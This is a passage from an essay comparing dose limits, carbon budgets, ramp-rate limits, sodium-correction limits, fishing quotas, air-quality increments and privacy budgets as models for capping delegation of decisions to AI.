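In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative ready for use, and it refused to treat any fixed dose as a safe threshold for cancer. The annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public would generally stay. However, the NRC proposed removing ALARA, arguing that inspectors could apply it inconsistently and that it gave operators no clear point at which to stop reducing doses. The proposal would replace it with training above 1 mSv a year, individual monitoring above 5 mSv and stricter measures close to the limit. Weighing costs against the reference price would be one acceptable way to decide on further protection.

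Another change would let workers carry over unused dose from earlier years. With written approval in advance, a worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year, provided that the total for that year and the previous four stayed within 250 mSv. The five-year limit would lower the 100 mSv only for someone who had received more than 150 mSv in the previous four years. Few workers receive anything like that much, so the effective limit for planned work would be 100 mSv in one year, which is all that the ICRP allows over five.

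The NRC would also delete a limit on the hourly dose rate in areas open to the public. It argues that a person could receive the full annual limit of 1 mSv in an instant with minimal effect on safety. If so, the annual limit is enough, for the same reason that NIOSH saw no need for a separate ceiling on continuous noise.

The removal of ALARA is harder to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC has confirmed the science behind ALARA. The NRC replies that it is restoring the principle's original emphasis on what is reasonable. But it also says that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the permitted dose, and it credits this to practices based mostly on ALARA. If that is right, ALARA has done more than the budget to keep doses low, and the budget alone would let them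 rise a long way.

In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the commission is "just removing the ambiguity". Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors, where operators could keep their current programmes. Companies designing new, smaller reactors could plan from the start for the limits and the steps below them, with no general duty to go lower.

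## Carbon budgets: one total shared by everyone

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a chosen limit, such as the 1.5 °C in the 2015 Paris Agreement. All countries share this budget because they emit into the same atmosphere, whereas radiation workers each have their own dose limit. Each tonne that one country emits leaves a tonne less for the others. The world now emits about 43 gigatonnes (Gt), or 43 billion tonnes, a year.

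### Why the total decides the warming

Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 people have ever emitted, and it hardly matters when they emitted it. This is surprising because oceans and plants keep removing CO2 from the air. Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the main yearly count of emissions, reports that over the past decade oceans absorbed 27% of CO2 emissions and land absorbed 22%.

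If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing CO2, which would tend to cool the planet's surface. But the deep ocean would also keep warming in response to past emissions, and as it warmed it would draw less heat from the surface, which would tend to make the surface warmer. The same slow mixing of deep water controls both processes, so they would roughly cancel and the surface temperature would stay about the same. In the terms used earlier for poisons, there is almost no recovery on a human timescale, so the count should never reset.

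The line is straight because two more effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted, so more stays in the air. *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019) reports that the relationship holds up to about 7,300 Gt of total emissions, well beyond any budget for 1.5 or 2 °C.

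### The formula

Rogelj and colleagues calculate the remaining budget B as

B = (L − H − N − Z) / w − F.

L is the temperature limit and H is the warming people have caused so far. N is the future warming expected from everything other than CO2, such as methane. Z is any warming still to come after CO2 emissions stop. Dividing by w, the warming per tonne of CO2, turns the remaining degrees into tonnes. F allows for feedbacks that climate models leave out, such as CO2 from thawing permafrost.

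Suppose 0.1 °C is left and w is 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. Before any corrections, the budget is 0.1/0.45 × 1,000, or about 220 Gt, which is roughly five years of current emissions. Each hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 Gt, or six months of emissions.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) applies the full formula to the 1.5 °C limit. It sets H at 1.24 °C (the average for 2016 to 2025), N at 0.10 °C and Z at zero. That leaves 0.16 °C, or about 360 Gt counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted 213 Gt of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 Gt. About 130 Gt remained at the start of 2026, a little over three years of emissions.

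The best estimate of Z is zero, but the margin of error is wide. There is a real chance that the temperature would rise or fall by more than 15% of total warming after emissions stopped. At 1.5 °C of warming, that is over 0.2 °C, equivalent to about 500 Gt, far more than the whole remaining budget.

Even so, w is a single number that scientists can estimate from both observations and models. Nobody has a comparable figure for delegation to AI, such as the loss of human influence per point-month of delegated decisions. Without one, a cumulative budget for delegation could still be a sensible precaution, but nobody could calculate it from a chosen limit on harm.

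### The latest budgets

The estimates by Forster and colleagues depend heavily on how sure one wants to be of staying below the limit.

| Warming limit | 83% chance | 67% chance | 50% chance | 17% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 30 Gt | 80 Gt | 130 Gt | 340 Gt |
| 1.7 °C | 300 Gt | 390 Gt | 500 Gt | 930 Gt |
| 2.0 °C | 690 Gt | 860 Gt | 1,050 Gt | 1,800 Gt |

These chances reflect only the uncertainty in w. The IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, gives a likely range for w equivalent to 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2. The top of that range is a bit more than twice the bottom, but the 1.5 °C budget in the table varies more than tenfold because the calculation subtracts the same 220 Gt whatever w is. When most of a budget has been used, a modest uncertainty about its original size is large relative to what remains.

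Any figure in the table could also be about 200 Gt higher or lower, depending on how far countries cut emissions of other gases. That is enough to make the 1.5 °C budget negative, which would mean the world is already committed to exceeding the limit.

The Global Carbon Project, an international research network, publishes an estimate every November. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives 150 Gt for 1.5 °C, or less than four years of emissions. A year earlier, its figures were 170 Gt for 1.5 °C, 525 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,055 Gt for 2 °C, as CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) reports. The two groups nearly agree about 2 °C, but their estimates for 1.5 °C at the start of 2026 differ by 40 Gt, almost a third of the smaller estimate.

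### Dividing the total

A global budget doesn't set a limit for any one country until governments divide it, and they have never agreed how. Splitting 130 Gt equally among the world's people would give each person about 16 tonnes. China and India, which have similar populations, would each get a little over 22 Gt. Splitting it in proportion to present emissions would roughly double China's share, to about 42 Gt, because China produces 32% of fossil emissions. It would cut India's share by about half, to about 10 Gt.

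A third approach counts past emissions too. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but has produced roughly a quarter of all fossil CO2 since 1850, far more than an equal share of the historical total. Defenders of rich countries reply that earlier generations didn't know the harm they were doing. That argument is reasonable for emissions in 1900 but much weaker for those since 1990. The approach is also becoming less favorable to China, whose cumulative fossil emissions passed the European Union's in 2026, according to Friedlingstein.

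The Paris Agreement avoids the dispute by letting every country choose its own target. As a result, the world can exceed the budget even if every country meets its target.

### The UK's five-year budgets

The United Kingdom was the first country to make national carbon budgets legally binding. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers set a cap on greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years before it begins. An independent Climate Change Committee advises them. The caps fall from 3,018 million tonnes for 2008–2012 to 965 million for 2033–2037. They include greenhouse gases other than CO2, converted into the amount of CO2 that would have a similar warming effect.

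The UK set its caps as steps towards a target for 2050, not as its share of a global budget. In 2008 the committee assumed that everyone in the world would emit about the same amount in 2050, roughly two tonnes each, which meant a cut of 80% for the UK. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. If the remaining 130 Gt were divided equally per person, the UK would get about 1.1 Gt from 2026 onwards. Its caps allow about 3.5 Gt from 2026 to 2037. That figure includes other greenhouse gases, but the carbon dioxide alone is more than twice an equal share.

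The UK has stayed within its first three budgets, with 36, 384 and 391 million tonnes to spare. The Act lets ministers carry a surplus forward into the next period. This has caused an argument each time the surplus was large. In 2019 they carried forward 88 million tonnes against the committee's advice, as a reserve in case the methods for measuring emissions changed. In 2024 the committee again advised against carrying anything forward.

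There is a decent case for carrying a surplus forward. If only the total matters, a tonne saved in 2020 makes up for an extra tonne in 2025, and a country that cuts early shouldn't be penalised for it. The American proposal to let radiation workers carry over unused dose uses the same reasoning. But the committee pointed out that much of the surplus came from events such as the pandemic, which did little to prepare the country for later cuts. Adding 391 million tonnes to the fourth budget, for 2023–2027, would have raised it from 1,950 to 2,341 million. UK emissions were about 406 million tonnes in 2022, so five years at that level would have totalled 2,030 million, exceeding the original budget but staying within the enlarged one.

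I think the committee was right because the UK doesn't set its caps to add up to a fixed fair share of a global total, so the saved tonnes aren't owed to anyone.

The Act makes the minister legally responsible for meeting each budget but sets no fine for missing one. Courts can still review the government's plans. The High Court found them unlawful in 2022, partly because the minister had too little information about what each policy would achieve, and again in 2024. Parliament can change or repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it if elected.

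### When the budget runs out

No court can hold the whole world to 130 Gt, and even a treaty with penalties may not hold a single country to its total. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most rich countries fixed totals for 2008–2012, and a country that exceeded its total had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada was on course to exceed its total by a wide margin when it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty, and it never faced the penalty.

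In November 2025 Friedlingstein said in a Global Carbon Project statement that staying below 1.5 °C was "no longer plausible". The UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 1.9 °C if governments keep every promise they have made.

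Many scientists and governments now talk about overshoot, which means exceeding the limit and later bringing the temperature back down by removing CO2 from the air. Climate Action Tracker wants warming back below 1.5 °C by 2100, and ideally down to 1.2 or 1.3 °C. Overshoot leaves later generations to remove the CO2 emitted beyond the budget.

Lowering warming from 1.9 to 1.5 °C through CO2 removal alone would require removing about 890 Gt, or some 20 years of present emissions. New methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, removed 0.002 Gt in 2025, less than half an hour of fossil emissions. At that rate, lowering the temperature by 0.1 °C would take about 110,000 years. New forests remove far more, about 2.2 Gt a year, but this offsets only around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

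Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide later may not fully undo the effect of emitting it, either. Forster and colleagues consider the effects of emitting and removing a tonne roughly equal when emissions exceed the budget by a small amount, but in some models this holds less well for a large excess.

The budget also changes as the science improves. In 2018 the IPCC raised its estimates by about 300 Gt, mainly because of better methods. Between its 2020 figure and the 2026 estimate by Forster and colleagues, the 1.5 °C budget fell by about 370 Gt, but emissions accounted for only 250 Gt of that. Most of the remaining 120 Gt came from a new estimate of how much air pollution has reduced warming. The Global Carbon Project's figure, by contrast, fell by only 20 Gt in a year when the world emitted 43 Gt. If the project counted from the start of the following year both times, revisions added back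 about 23 Gt.

Even estimates of past emissions change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the project raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than researchers had thought. These corrections are made in good faith, but they give a government that has nearly used up its share a reason to wait for a new estimate that would let it emit more.

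### The abandoned limit on the rate of warming

Early advisers on climate policy also wanted to limit the rate of warming. In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases proposed limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade, alongside limits of 1 and 2 °C on total warming. One concern was that forests can't shift their range fast enough to follow a rapidly changing climate. In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change proposed limits of 2 °C in total and 0.2 °C per decade. It judged that adapting to faster warming would cost too much.

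Climate policy kept the limit on the level of warming but not the limit on its rate. European environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996 without a limit on speed, and the Paris Agreement also limits only the level. The UN climate convention of 1992 does say that greenhouse gases should stabilise soon enough for ecosystems to "adapt naturally", but it gives no number.

Part of the reason was probably that the IPCC, founded in 1988, soon replaced the advisory group as the main source of scientific advice, and the IPCC assesses evidence without recommending targets. The planet was also already warming faster than the 0.1 °C limit allowed, and no government could have slowed that warming much within a decade.

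Compliance with the limit would also have been hard to measure. Natural swings such as El Niño strongly affect the temperature over any ten years, so a government accused of breaking the limit could easily have blamed them. Between 2010 and 2019, the observed rate of warming was 0.37 °C per decade, but people caused only about 0.26 °C of it. Scientists can now separate the human and natural contributions, though with a wide margin of error.

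A speed limit on warming also gives countries a reason not to clean up sulphur pollution. This pollution, which comes from coal and shipping, cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, so reducing it speeds up warming. Forster and colleagues find that its decline was the main reason human-caused warming accelerated after the 2000s. A country that cut sulphur pollution to protect its citizens' lungs could therefore have broken the limit.

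Research published in 2009 gave the level limit a practical advantage by showing how to convert it into a fixed total of CO2. The German council proposed a global carbon budget the same year. A limit on the speed of warming also converts into tonnes, because the yearly warming from CO2 is roughly w (0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt) times yearly emissions. A limit of 0.1 °C per decade therefore allows about 22 Gt a year, and a limit of 0.2 °C allows about 44 Gt. If CO2 were the only cause of warming, the looser limit would allow today's record emissions to continue forever, adding a degree every 50 years.

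All human causes together now warm the planet by 0.27 °C per decade (likely range 0.2 to 0.4 °C). That is almost three times the limit proposed in 1990 and probably above the one proposed in 1995. If governments had kept warming to 0.1 °C per decade from 1990, people would have caused about 0.35 °C of warming between 1990 and 2025, roughly half of what they did cause. Warming would have continued, but there would have been several more decades before it reached 1.5 °C.

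## Ramp rates and other speed limits

The proposed limit on the rate of warming rested partly on how fast forests can shift their range, which nobody could measure well. Grid operators, by contrast, know how quickly their power plants can change output, and from that they can calculate how quickly everything else on the grid can be allowed to change.

### From response time to speed limit

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment. Operators watch the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output, and adjust other plants to follow it. Suppose they hold 300 MW of reserve that takes ten minutes to arrive and comes in at a steady pace. The reserve grows by 30 MW a minute, so net load may not rise faster than 30 MW a minute. In general, if a reserve of size S takes a time T to arrive, the fastest safe change is

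r = S/T.

Most reserves also need time to start. If no reserve power arrives in the first minute, a rise of 30 MW a minute opens a gap of 30 MW, which remains while the reserve follows behind. If a grid can tolerate a gap of at most G and the reserve takes time d to start, r must also not exceed G/d. With a tolerable gap of 20 MW and a delay of one minute, the limit falls from 30 to 20 MW a minute. This is the R/τ rule for rate-induced tipping, with megawatts in place of distance.

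The speed limit is also safe only while the reserve lasts. A rise of 30 MW a minute uses all 300 MW in ten minutes and needs 1,800 MW if it lasts an hour, so operators have to start other plants before the reserve runs out.

### Solar plants and wind farms

A passing cloud can cut a solar plant's output very quickly. Puerto Rico's power authority limits solar plants to changes of 10% of capacity per minute, according to *Simulated PV power plant variability*, by Lave, Kleissl and colleagues. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, reproduces the authority's requirements for wind farms, which also include ramp rate control.

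A plant can easily slow a rise in its supply by holding back some output, but slowing a fall takes stored energy. If a cloud cuts a 100 MW solar plant from full output to 20 MW, the 10% rule lets its supply to the grid fall by only 10 MW a minute. A battery has to fill the gap, which starts at 80 MW and closes over eight minutes, and that takes about 5.3 megawatt-hours. Lave and colleagues point out that developers find it hard to size the storage before a plant is built, since they don't yet know how much its output will vary.

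A limit on each plant doesn't cap the total for the grid. If every plant ramps at 10% a minute, 300 MW of solar capacity uses exactly the 30 MW a minute in the example, but 1,000 MW could use 100 MW a minute. The total is usually lower because clouds rarely reach every plant at once. Even so, an operator who sets the limit when there are few plants may have to tighten it as more are built, or buy faster reserves.

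### Cooling a reactor vessel

Operators of American nuclear plants typically may not heat or cool the reactor vessel by more than 100 °F (56 °C) in any hour. The limit gives heat time to move through the steel wall. If the water inside cools too quickly, the hotter steel behind the inner surface keeps that surface from shrinking fully, and the resulting tension can make existing cracks grow.

If the water cools steadily at a rate r, the temperature difference across a wall of thickness L settles at about

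rL²/(2α),

where α, the thermal diffusivity, describes how fast heat spreads through the steel. For a wall 20 cm thick, with α at about 0.1 cm² per second, cooling by 56 °C an hour produces a difference of about 31 °C. A wall half as thick could cool four times as fast under the same stress.

A sudden drop of 56 °C, followed by an hour at constant temperature, would stay within the hourly limit. But the temperature difference across the wall would briefly approach 56 °C, nearly twice the difference under steady cooling. The one-hour window is too long to prevent this because heat takes roughly half an hour to pass through the wall.

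### Data centres

Data centres now cause the same problem on the demand side. When thousands of chips train an AI model in step, they all draw full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. If a data centre's demand falls by 100 MW in one second, that is a rate of 6,000 MW a minute, 200 times what the reserve in the example could follow. Demand may also return to its old level a second later, so a meter that takes one reading a minute could miss the swing.

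In May 2026 NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, published a voluntary guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), that covers such oscillations. The American Public Power Association quotes its warning that these events can leave operators "little to no time to respond". NERC also issued an alert that month, and Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that grid planners should ask data centres for their ramp rates, among other details. Recipients had until 3 August to answer 33 questions.

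In June 2026, California's grid operator, CAISO, proposed a ramp rate limit for large loads in its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal*. Alberta issued connection requirements for data centres the same month. In *Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*, the province's grid operator, AESO, had given steep ramp rates as one reason for writing them. NERC's mandatory standards for large loads were still in draft in mid-2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*.

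A data centre can comply with a ramp-rate limit by installing batteries, or by giving its chips pointless calculations to do during pauses in their work. The second method is cheap to install but wastes electricity.

### Low blood sodium and the cost of going slowly

Going slowly can also do harm. Doctors treating severe hyponatremia, a dangerously low level of sodium in the blood, have argued about this for 40 years. A normal level is 135 to 145 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and most studies call a level below 120 severe.

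Low blood sodium draws water into brain cells, which swell. *Hypotonic Hyponatremia* (Garrett, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cells limit the swelling by losing salts quickly and then, over up to 48 hours, other dissolved substances. The cells need time to reverse this loss. If treatment raises sodium too fast, water leaves the adapted cells and they shrink, which can cause osmotic demyelination syndrome (ODS), a rare form of brain damage that is sometimes permanent.

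American and European guidelines limit the rise in blood sodium to 10 to 12 mmol/L in any 24 hours and 18 in any 48, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Many doctors aim for at most 8 a day in patients at high risk. Under the 48-hour limit, a patient whose sodium rises by 12 on the first day is allowed a rise of only 6 on the next.

*Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit* traces these numbers to small groups of patients. Nobody calculated them from the response time of brain cells. In 12 cases of osmotic demyelination syndrome that doctors confirmed by autopsy, sodium had risen by at least 20 mmol/L over one to three days. A later series found no cases among patients whose sodium rose by less than 12 mmol/L in 24 hours and 18 mmol/L in 48 hours. Doctors have since regularly reported cases in patients who stayed within those limits.

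Several large studies of hospital records now link slow correction to more deaths. *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis* (Seethapathy, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,274 patients with sodium below 120 mmol/L. In hospital, 13% of patients died when their sodium rose by less than 6 mmol/L in a day, 8% when it rose by 6 to 10, and 5% when it rose by more. *Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (2025) pooled 16 such studies, with 11,811 patients. Rapid correction, at 8 to 10 mmol/L a day or more, was associated with 32 fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than slow correction, and 221 fewer than very slow correction.

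The largest single study, published in January 2026, included 13,988 patients. The adjusted risk of death within 90 days or delayed neurological harm was 9 percentage points lower with fast correction (above 12 a day) than with slow correction (below 8), according to Medical Dialogues' *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia*. Kaiser Permanente's *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes* reports that this held even for patients with known risk factors for ODS.

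The main objection is that sodium rises slowly in the sickest patients whatever their doctors do. Rondon-Berrios and Sterns (2024), in *Hyponatremia Correction Rates and Mortality*, point out that people with advanced cancer, heart failure or cirrhosis have trouble getting rid of excess water, which slows the rise, and are also more likely to die. Someone whose low sodium came from a drug or from drinking too much water can shed the water within hours. Only 12% of the patients in the 2023 study received concentrated saline, so doctors probably didn't choose most of the fast corrections. In most studies, sodium was also normal or nearly normal by the time patients died.

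When Seethapathy and colleagues weighted the groups to make them more alike, the advantage of going faster than 10 a day disappeared. The higher mortality below 6 a day remained, which is some evidence against the objection, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

*Key predictors of mortality in profound hyponatremia beyond the correction rate* (Nagase, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection with data from 546 Japanese patients. Cancer had spread in 41% of those who died and 12% of those who survived. The correction rate ranked 14th of 59 factors in predicting death, but a weak predictor can still be a cause.

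A randomised trial could settle the matter, but *A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) barely tested it. In each group, 8.0% of patients died within 30 days, whether they received targeted correction or routine care. The 2,173 patients had mostly mild cases, with a median sodium of 127 mmol/L, and the average maximum change in sodium differed by only 1.3 mmol/L between the groups.

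The limit probably prevents some brain damage. *Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Patients Hospitalized with Hyponatremia* (MacMillan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) found 12 cases of ODS, five after rapid correction and seven without it. Rapid correction occurred in only 17.7% of admissions, so ODS was about three times as common after rapid correction as without it. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients that NEJM Journal Watch describes, about half the patients had their sodium corrected faster than 8 mmol/L a day, and that half had six of the seven ODS cases.

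The Swedish figures suggest that slow correction prevents a little over one case of ODS per 1,000 patients. If the pooled studies are right, it also causes 32 deaths per 1,000. Even if confounding explained 95% of those deaths, the rest would still outnumber the cases prevented. Confounding might well explain all of them, and the figure of 221 is too large to be a believable effect of a few millimoles. But the benefit is so small that even a little harm could outweigh it, so one strict limit for everyone is hard to justify. Sterns and Rondon-Berrios (2026), in *Revisiting New Data on the Mortality Benefit of Rapid Correction of Hyponatremia*, still recommend slow correction for patients at high risk of ODS, which seems reasonable until there are results from a larger trial.

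### Fishing quotas that fell too slowly

Speed limits can also make it harder to cut back. In the 2000s, several European fishery plans limited the yearly change in the permitted catch to 15% in either direction so that fishing businesses and processors could plan ahead. The limit works well while a fish stock is stable or growing.

Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes supports a catch of 20,000, or 20%, and then shrinks by 30% a year for two years, to 49,000 tonnes. The rule lets managers cut the catch only to 17,000 tonnes and then to 14,450. The fleet now takes 29% of the remaining fish, so fishing pressure has risen despite both cuts. Keeping the share at 20% would have required cutting the catch by just over half.

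Something similar happened with North Sea herring after several years in which few young fish survived. The European Union and Norway cut the main quota by 15% for 2006. Using an exception in their plan, they then cut it by 25% for 2007 and 41% for 2008. The small first cut spared the fleet for one year but made the later cuts harsher.

The commission that manages Pacific halibut for the United States and Canada took a different approach, known as "slow up, fast down". When its formula called for a higher catch, it allowed a third of the increase. When the formula called for a lower catch, it at first made half of the reduction, but in later years it made the full reduction.

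### When a limit should apply in one direction only

The halibut rule follows from the reason for having a speed limit. If harm occurs only when the limited quantity is too far above what the rest of the system can handle at that moment, reducing the quantity can't cause that harm, however fast it falls. In that case, the limit should apply only to increases, as the benefits office's cap of 5 points in any 12 months does.

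Catching fewer fish never causes overfishing. A sudden cut in the catch does hurt the crews, but a government can compensate them with money instead of letting them catch more fish.

A one-way limit could still discourage reductions if reversing them took years. The rolling window in the office's cap mostly prevents this. If the office has held its AI share at 40% for at least a year and drops to 20% after a scare, it can return to 40% at any time in the next 12 months. After that, it has to climb again from 20% at 5 points a year.

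The exception is a system in which a gap in either direction does harm. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, many data centres switched to backup power at once. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that the grid lost about 3,000 MW of demand and its frequency spiked. Each data centre was protecting itself, but together they endangered the grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records that Texas had approved a rule two weeks earlier requiring large computational loads to ride through disturbances in voltage and frequency. The rule took effect on 1 August.

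Reactor vessels have a similar problem in an emergency, when pumps may have to inject cold water into a hot vessel to keep the fuel from melting, even if this cools the vessel faster than the hourly limit allows. American regulations limit how brittle the vessel steel may become with age, so that it can survive the shock.

Whether a change can be safely reversed at speed also depends on how long ago it happened. In animals, lowering the sodium again soon after an overcorrection can reverse the brain damage, presumably because the cells have not yet adapted to the higher level. An office that handed 5% of its decisions to AI last month still has the staff who used to make them, and it can take the decisions back tomorrow. Ten years later those people may have left, and switching the AI off overnight would then leave applicants without decisions. A limit on delegation should therefore allow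 recent handovers to be reversed immediately, and the office needs enough trained staff to keep working if it has to reverse older ones in an emergency.

### The open end point

Doctors who limit how fast sodium rises have a target level, and reactor operators have a target temperature. The rate limit controls only how fast they get there. Delegation to AI has no agreed end point, and a limit based on response time can't supply one. If batteries deliver the same 300 MW of reserve in one minute instead of ten, the safe rate rises from 30 to 300 MW a minute. Similarly, better tools for checking AI decisions would justify faster delegation, whether AI already makes 20% of the decisions or 90%.

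A speed limit gives people time, as a waiting period between AI models would, but anyone who wants the office to stop at 50% also needs a level threshold.

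## Keeping the account: baselines, resets and relabelling

An inspector can check a level threshold with one reading, but checking a cumulative budget or a rate-of-change limit also requires earlier readings. The inspector therefore has to know when the count began, what it included and whether anyone has since changed the definitions. Errors in these records can loosen a limit even if the number in the rule stays the same. American air pollution law shows what can go wrong with baselines, Apple's privacy settings show what can go wrong with resets, and Australian mortgage lending shows what can go wrong with labels.

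### A dated baseline for clean air

The US Clean Air Act sets national standards for the main air pollutants. On their own, these would let the cleanest parts of the country become as polluted as the standards allow. In 1977 Congress therefore added rules for the "prevention of significant deterioration", which cap the increase in pollution over a baseline in places that already meet the standards. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration for Nitrogen Oxides* (2005), a rule from the Environmental Protection Agency, describes the aim as preserving air quality in national parks and other areas that meet the standards.

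The permitted increase, or increment, depends on the area's class. Class I covers the larger national parks and wilderness areas, and Class II covers nearly everywhere else. The Illinois General Assembly's *Ambient Air Increments*, the state's version of the federal rule, lists the increments in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

| Pollutant | Averaged over | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|---|
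| Fine particles (PM2.5) | A year | 1 | 4 |
| | 24 hours | 2 | 9 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometres (PM10) | A year | 4 | 17 |
| | 24 hours | 8 | 30 |
| Sulphur dioxide | A year | 2 | 20 |
| | 24 hours | 5 | 91 |
| | 3 hours | 25 | 512 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | A year | 2.5 | 25 |

The national standard for nitrogen dioxide is a yearly average of about 100 µg/m³. If the baseline is 10 µg/m³, the concentration may rise to 12.5 in a national park and to 35 in a Class II county. Because the baseline stays fixed, an increment (the allowed rise) is strictly a level threshold, though the threshold differs from place to place.

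Each new permit uses up part of the increment. Anyone who wants to build or expand a large plant has to show, usually with a computer model, that its emissions, combined with all other changes since the baseline, will not exceed the standard or the increment. Whoever applies first generally gets the available increment. Suppose a power station would add 15 µg/m³ of nitrogen dioxide at the worst-affected point in a Class II area. That leaves 10 µg/m³ for later applicants. A cement works that would add 12 has to fit better controls, get another plant to cut its emissions, or build somewhere else.

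The baseline has two dates. For sulphur dioxide and the larger particles, new construction at large plants counts from January 1975. Growth in everything else, including small factories and traffic, counts only from the day somebody first submits a complete application for a large plant in that area, which can be any time after August 1977. Until then, any growth in small sources raises the baseline. Neighbouring areas can therefore have baseline dates decades apart. The rule for nitrogen dioxide works the same way with later dates. If small sources raise the concentration in a Class II county from 10 to 18 µg/m³ before the first application, the county's ceiling becomes 43 instead of 35.

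Air monitors can't show how much of an increment remains, because they measure old and new pollution together, and often nobody measured the air on the baseline date. For at least the first 30 years, regulators also mostly avoided calculating baseline concentrations or ceilings, so there was little to compare a measurement with. Permit offices instead work from an inventory of changes in emissions since the baseline date. If a boiler is missing from the inventory, its pollution isn't counted against the increment. Overestimating a plant's emissions at the baseline date has a similar effect, because it makes later growth look smaller.

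An exemption for small contributions left another gap. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) added the increments for fine particles and screening levels. Under the text reproduced in *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, a plant passed the test automatically if it would add less than 0.3 µg/m³ to the yearly average in a Class II area, or less than 0.06 in Class I. Fourteen plants adding 0.29 each at the same spot would all have passed, but together they would have exceeded the Class II increment of 4. A federal appeals court threw out the exemption in 2013, after EPA conceded that the exemption gave permit offices no discretion to look further when an increment was nearly used up. A cap on delegation that ignored any AI tool deciding under 1% of an office's cases would have the same flaw, because the office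 could use 50 such tools to decide nearly half its cases without any of them counting toward the cap.

### What a privacy budget measures

Statistical agencies publish totals and averages, but enough of these can reveal one person's answers. If a firm publishes its total wage bill before and after somebody joins, anyone can work out the new person's salary. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this, which agencies provide by adding random noise to what they publish. It requires that for any two sets of data differing in one person's record, and for any set of possible results E,

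P(E with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(E without it),

and the same with the two sides swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person. Suppose an outsider thinks it 50% likely that a neighbour's record is in a hospital database. After one answer with ε = 1, the odds can rise from 1 to at most 2.7, which is a probability of 73%. With ε = 0.1, the most the outsider can reach is 52.5%.

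Each further answer adds to the loss. If the hospital draws fresh noise every time, the probabilities multiply, so the factors do too: e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). The total loss from k queries is therefore at most kε, so an agency can budget ε.

Suppose the hospital sets a total budget of 1 and outsiders ask how many patients have various illnesses. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 per question, answers are off by 10 patients on average, and the budget runs out after ten questions. To answer 100 questions, the hospital would have to use only 0.01 on each, which raises the average error to 100 patients. Without a budget, someone could ask the same question 1,000 times at ε = 0.1 and average the answers. The typical error would then be less than half a patient, so rounding would usually give the exact count.

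The US Census Bureau (2021) used this method for the 2020 census. It set a total of ε = 19.61 for the file that states use to redraw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. Its accounting method was finer than simple addition but allows a tiny chance of exceeding the bound. In the worst case, 17.14 lets an outsider's odds rise by a factor of about 28 million. The real protection may be much better, but the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that it is hard to know how much protection such high values give.

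The budget also grew as publication approached. The first test files used 4.0 for data on people. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced 10.3 for the next test file and noted that the Bureau had expected to end well above the earlier figure. Two months later, after feedback from data users, the same internal committee chose 17.14. The committee had good reasons to want accuracy, including enforcement of the Voting Rights Act. But users could see the errors in each test file, while nobody could point to a particular person whom the larger budget would expose, so most of the pressure was to raise the budget.

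The total also leaves out the figures the Bureau published without noise, such as the population of each state. It doesn't cover later files from the same census, which had their own budgets.

### Apple's daily renewal

In 2016 Apple began using differential privacy to collect data such as emoji and newly typed words from customers who agreed to share them. Each device adds noise to the data before sending it. Apple didn't publish its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out from the software on a Mac for their paper *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*.

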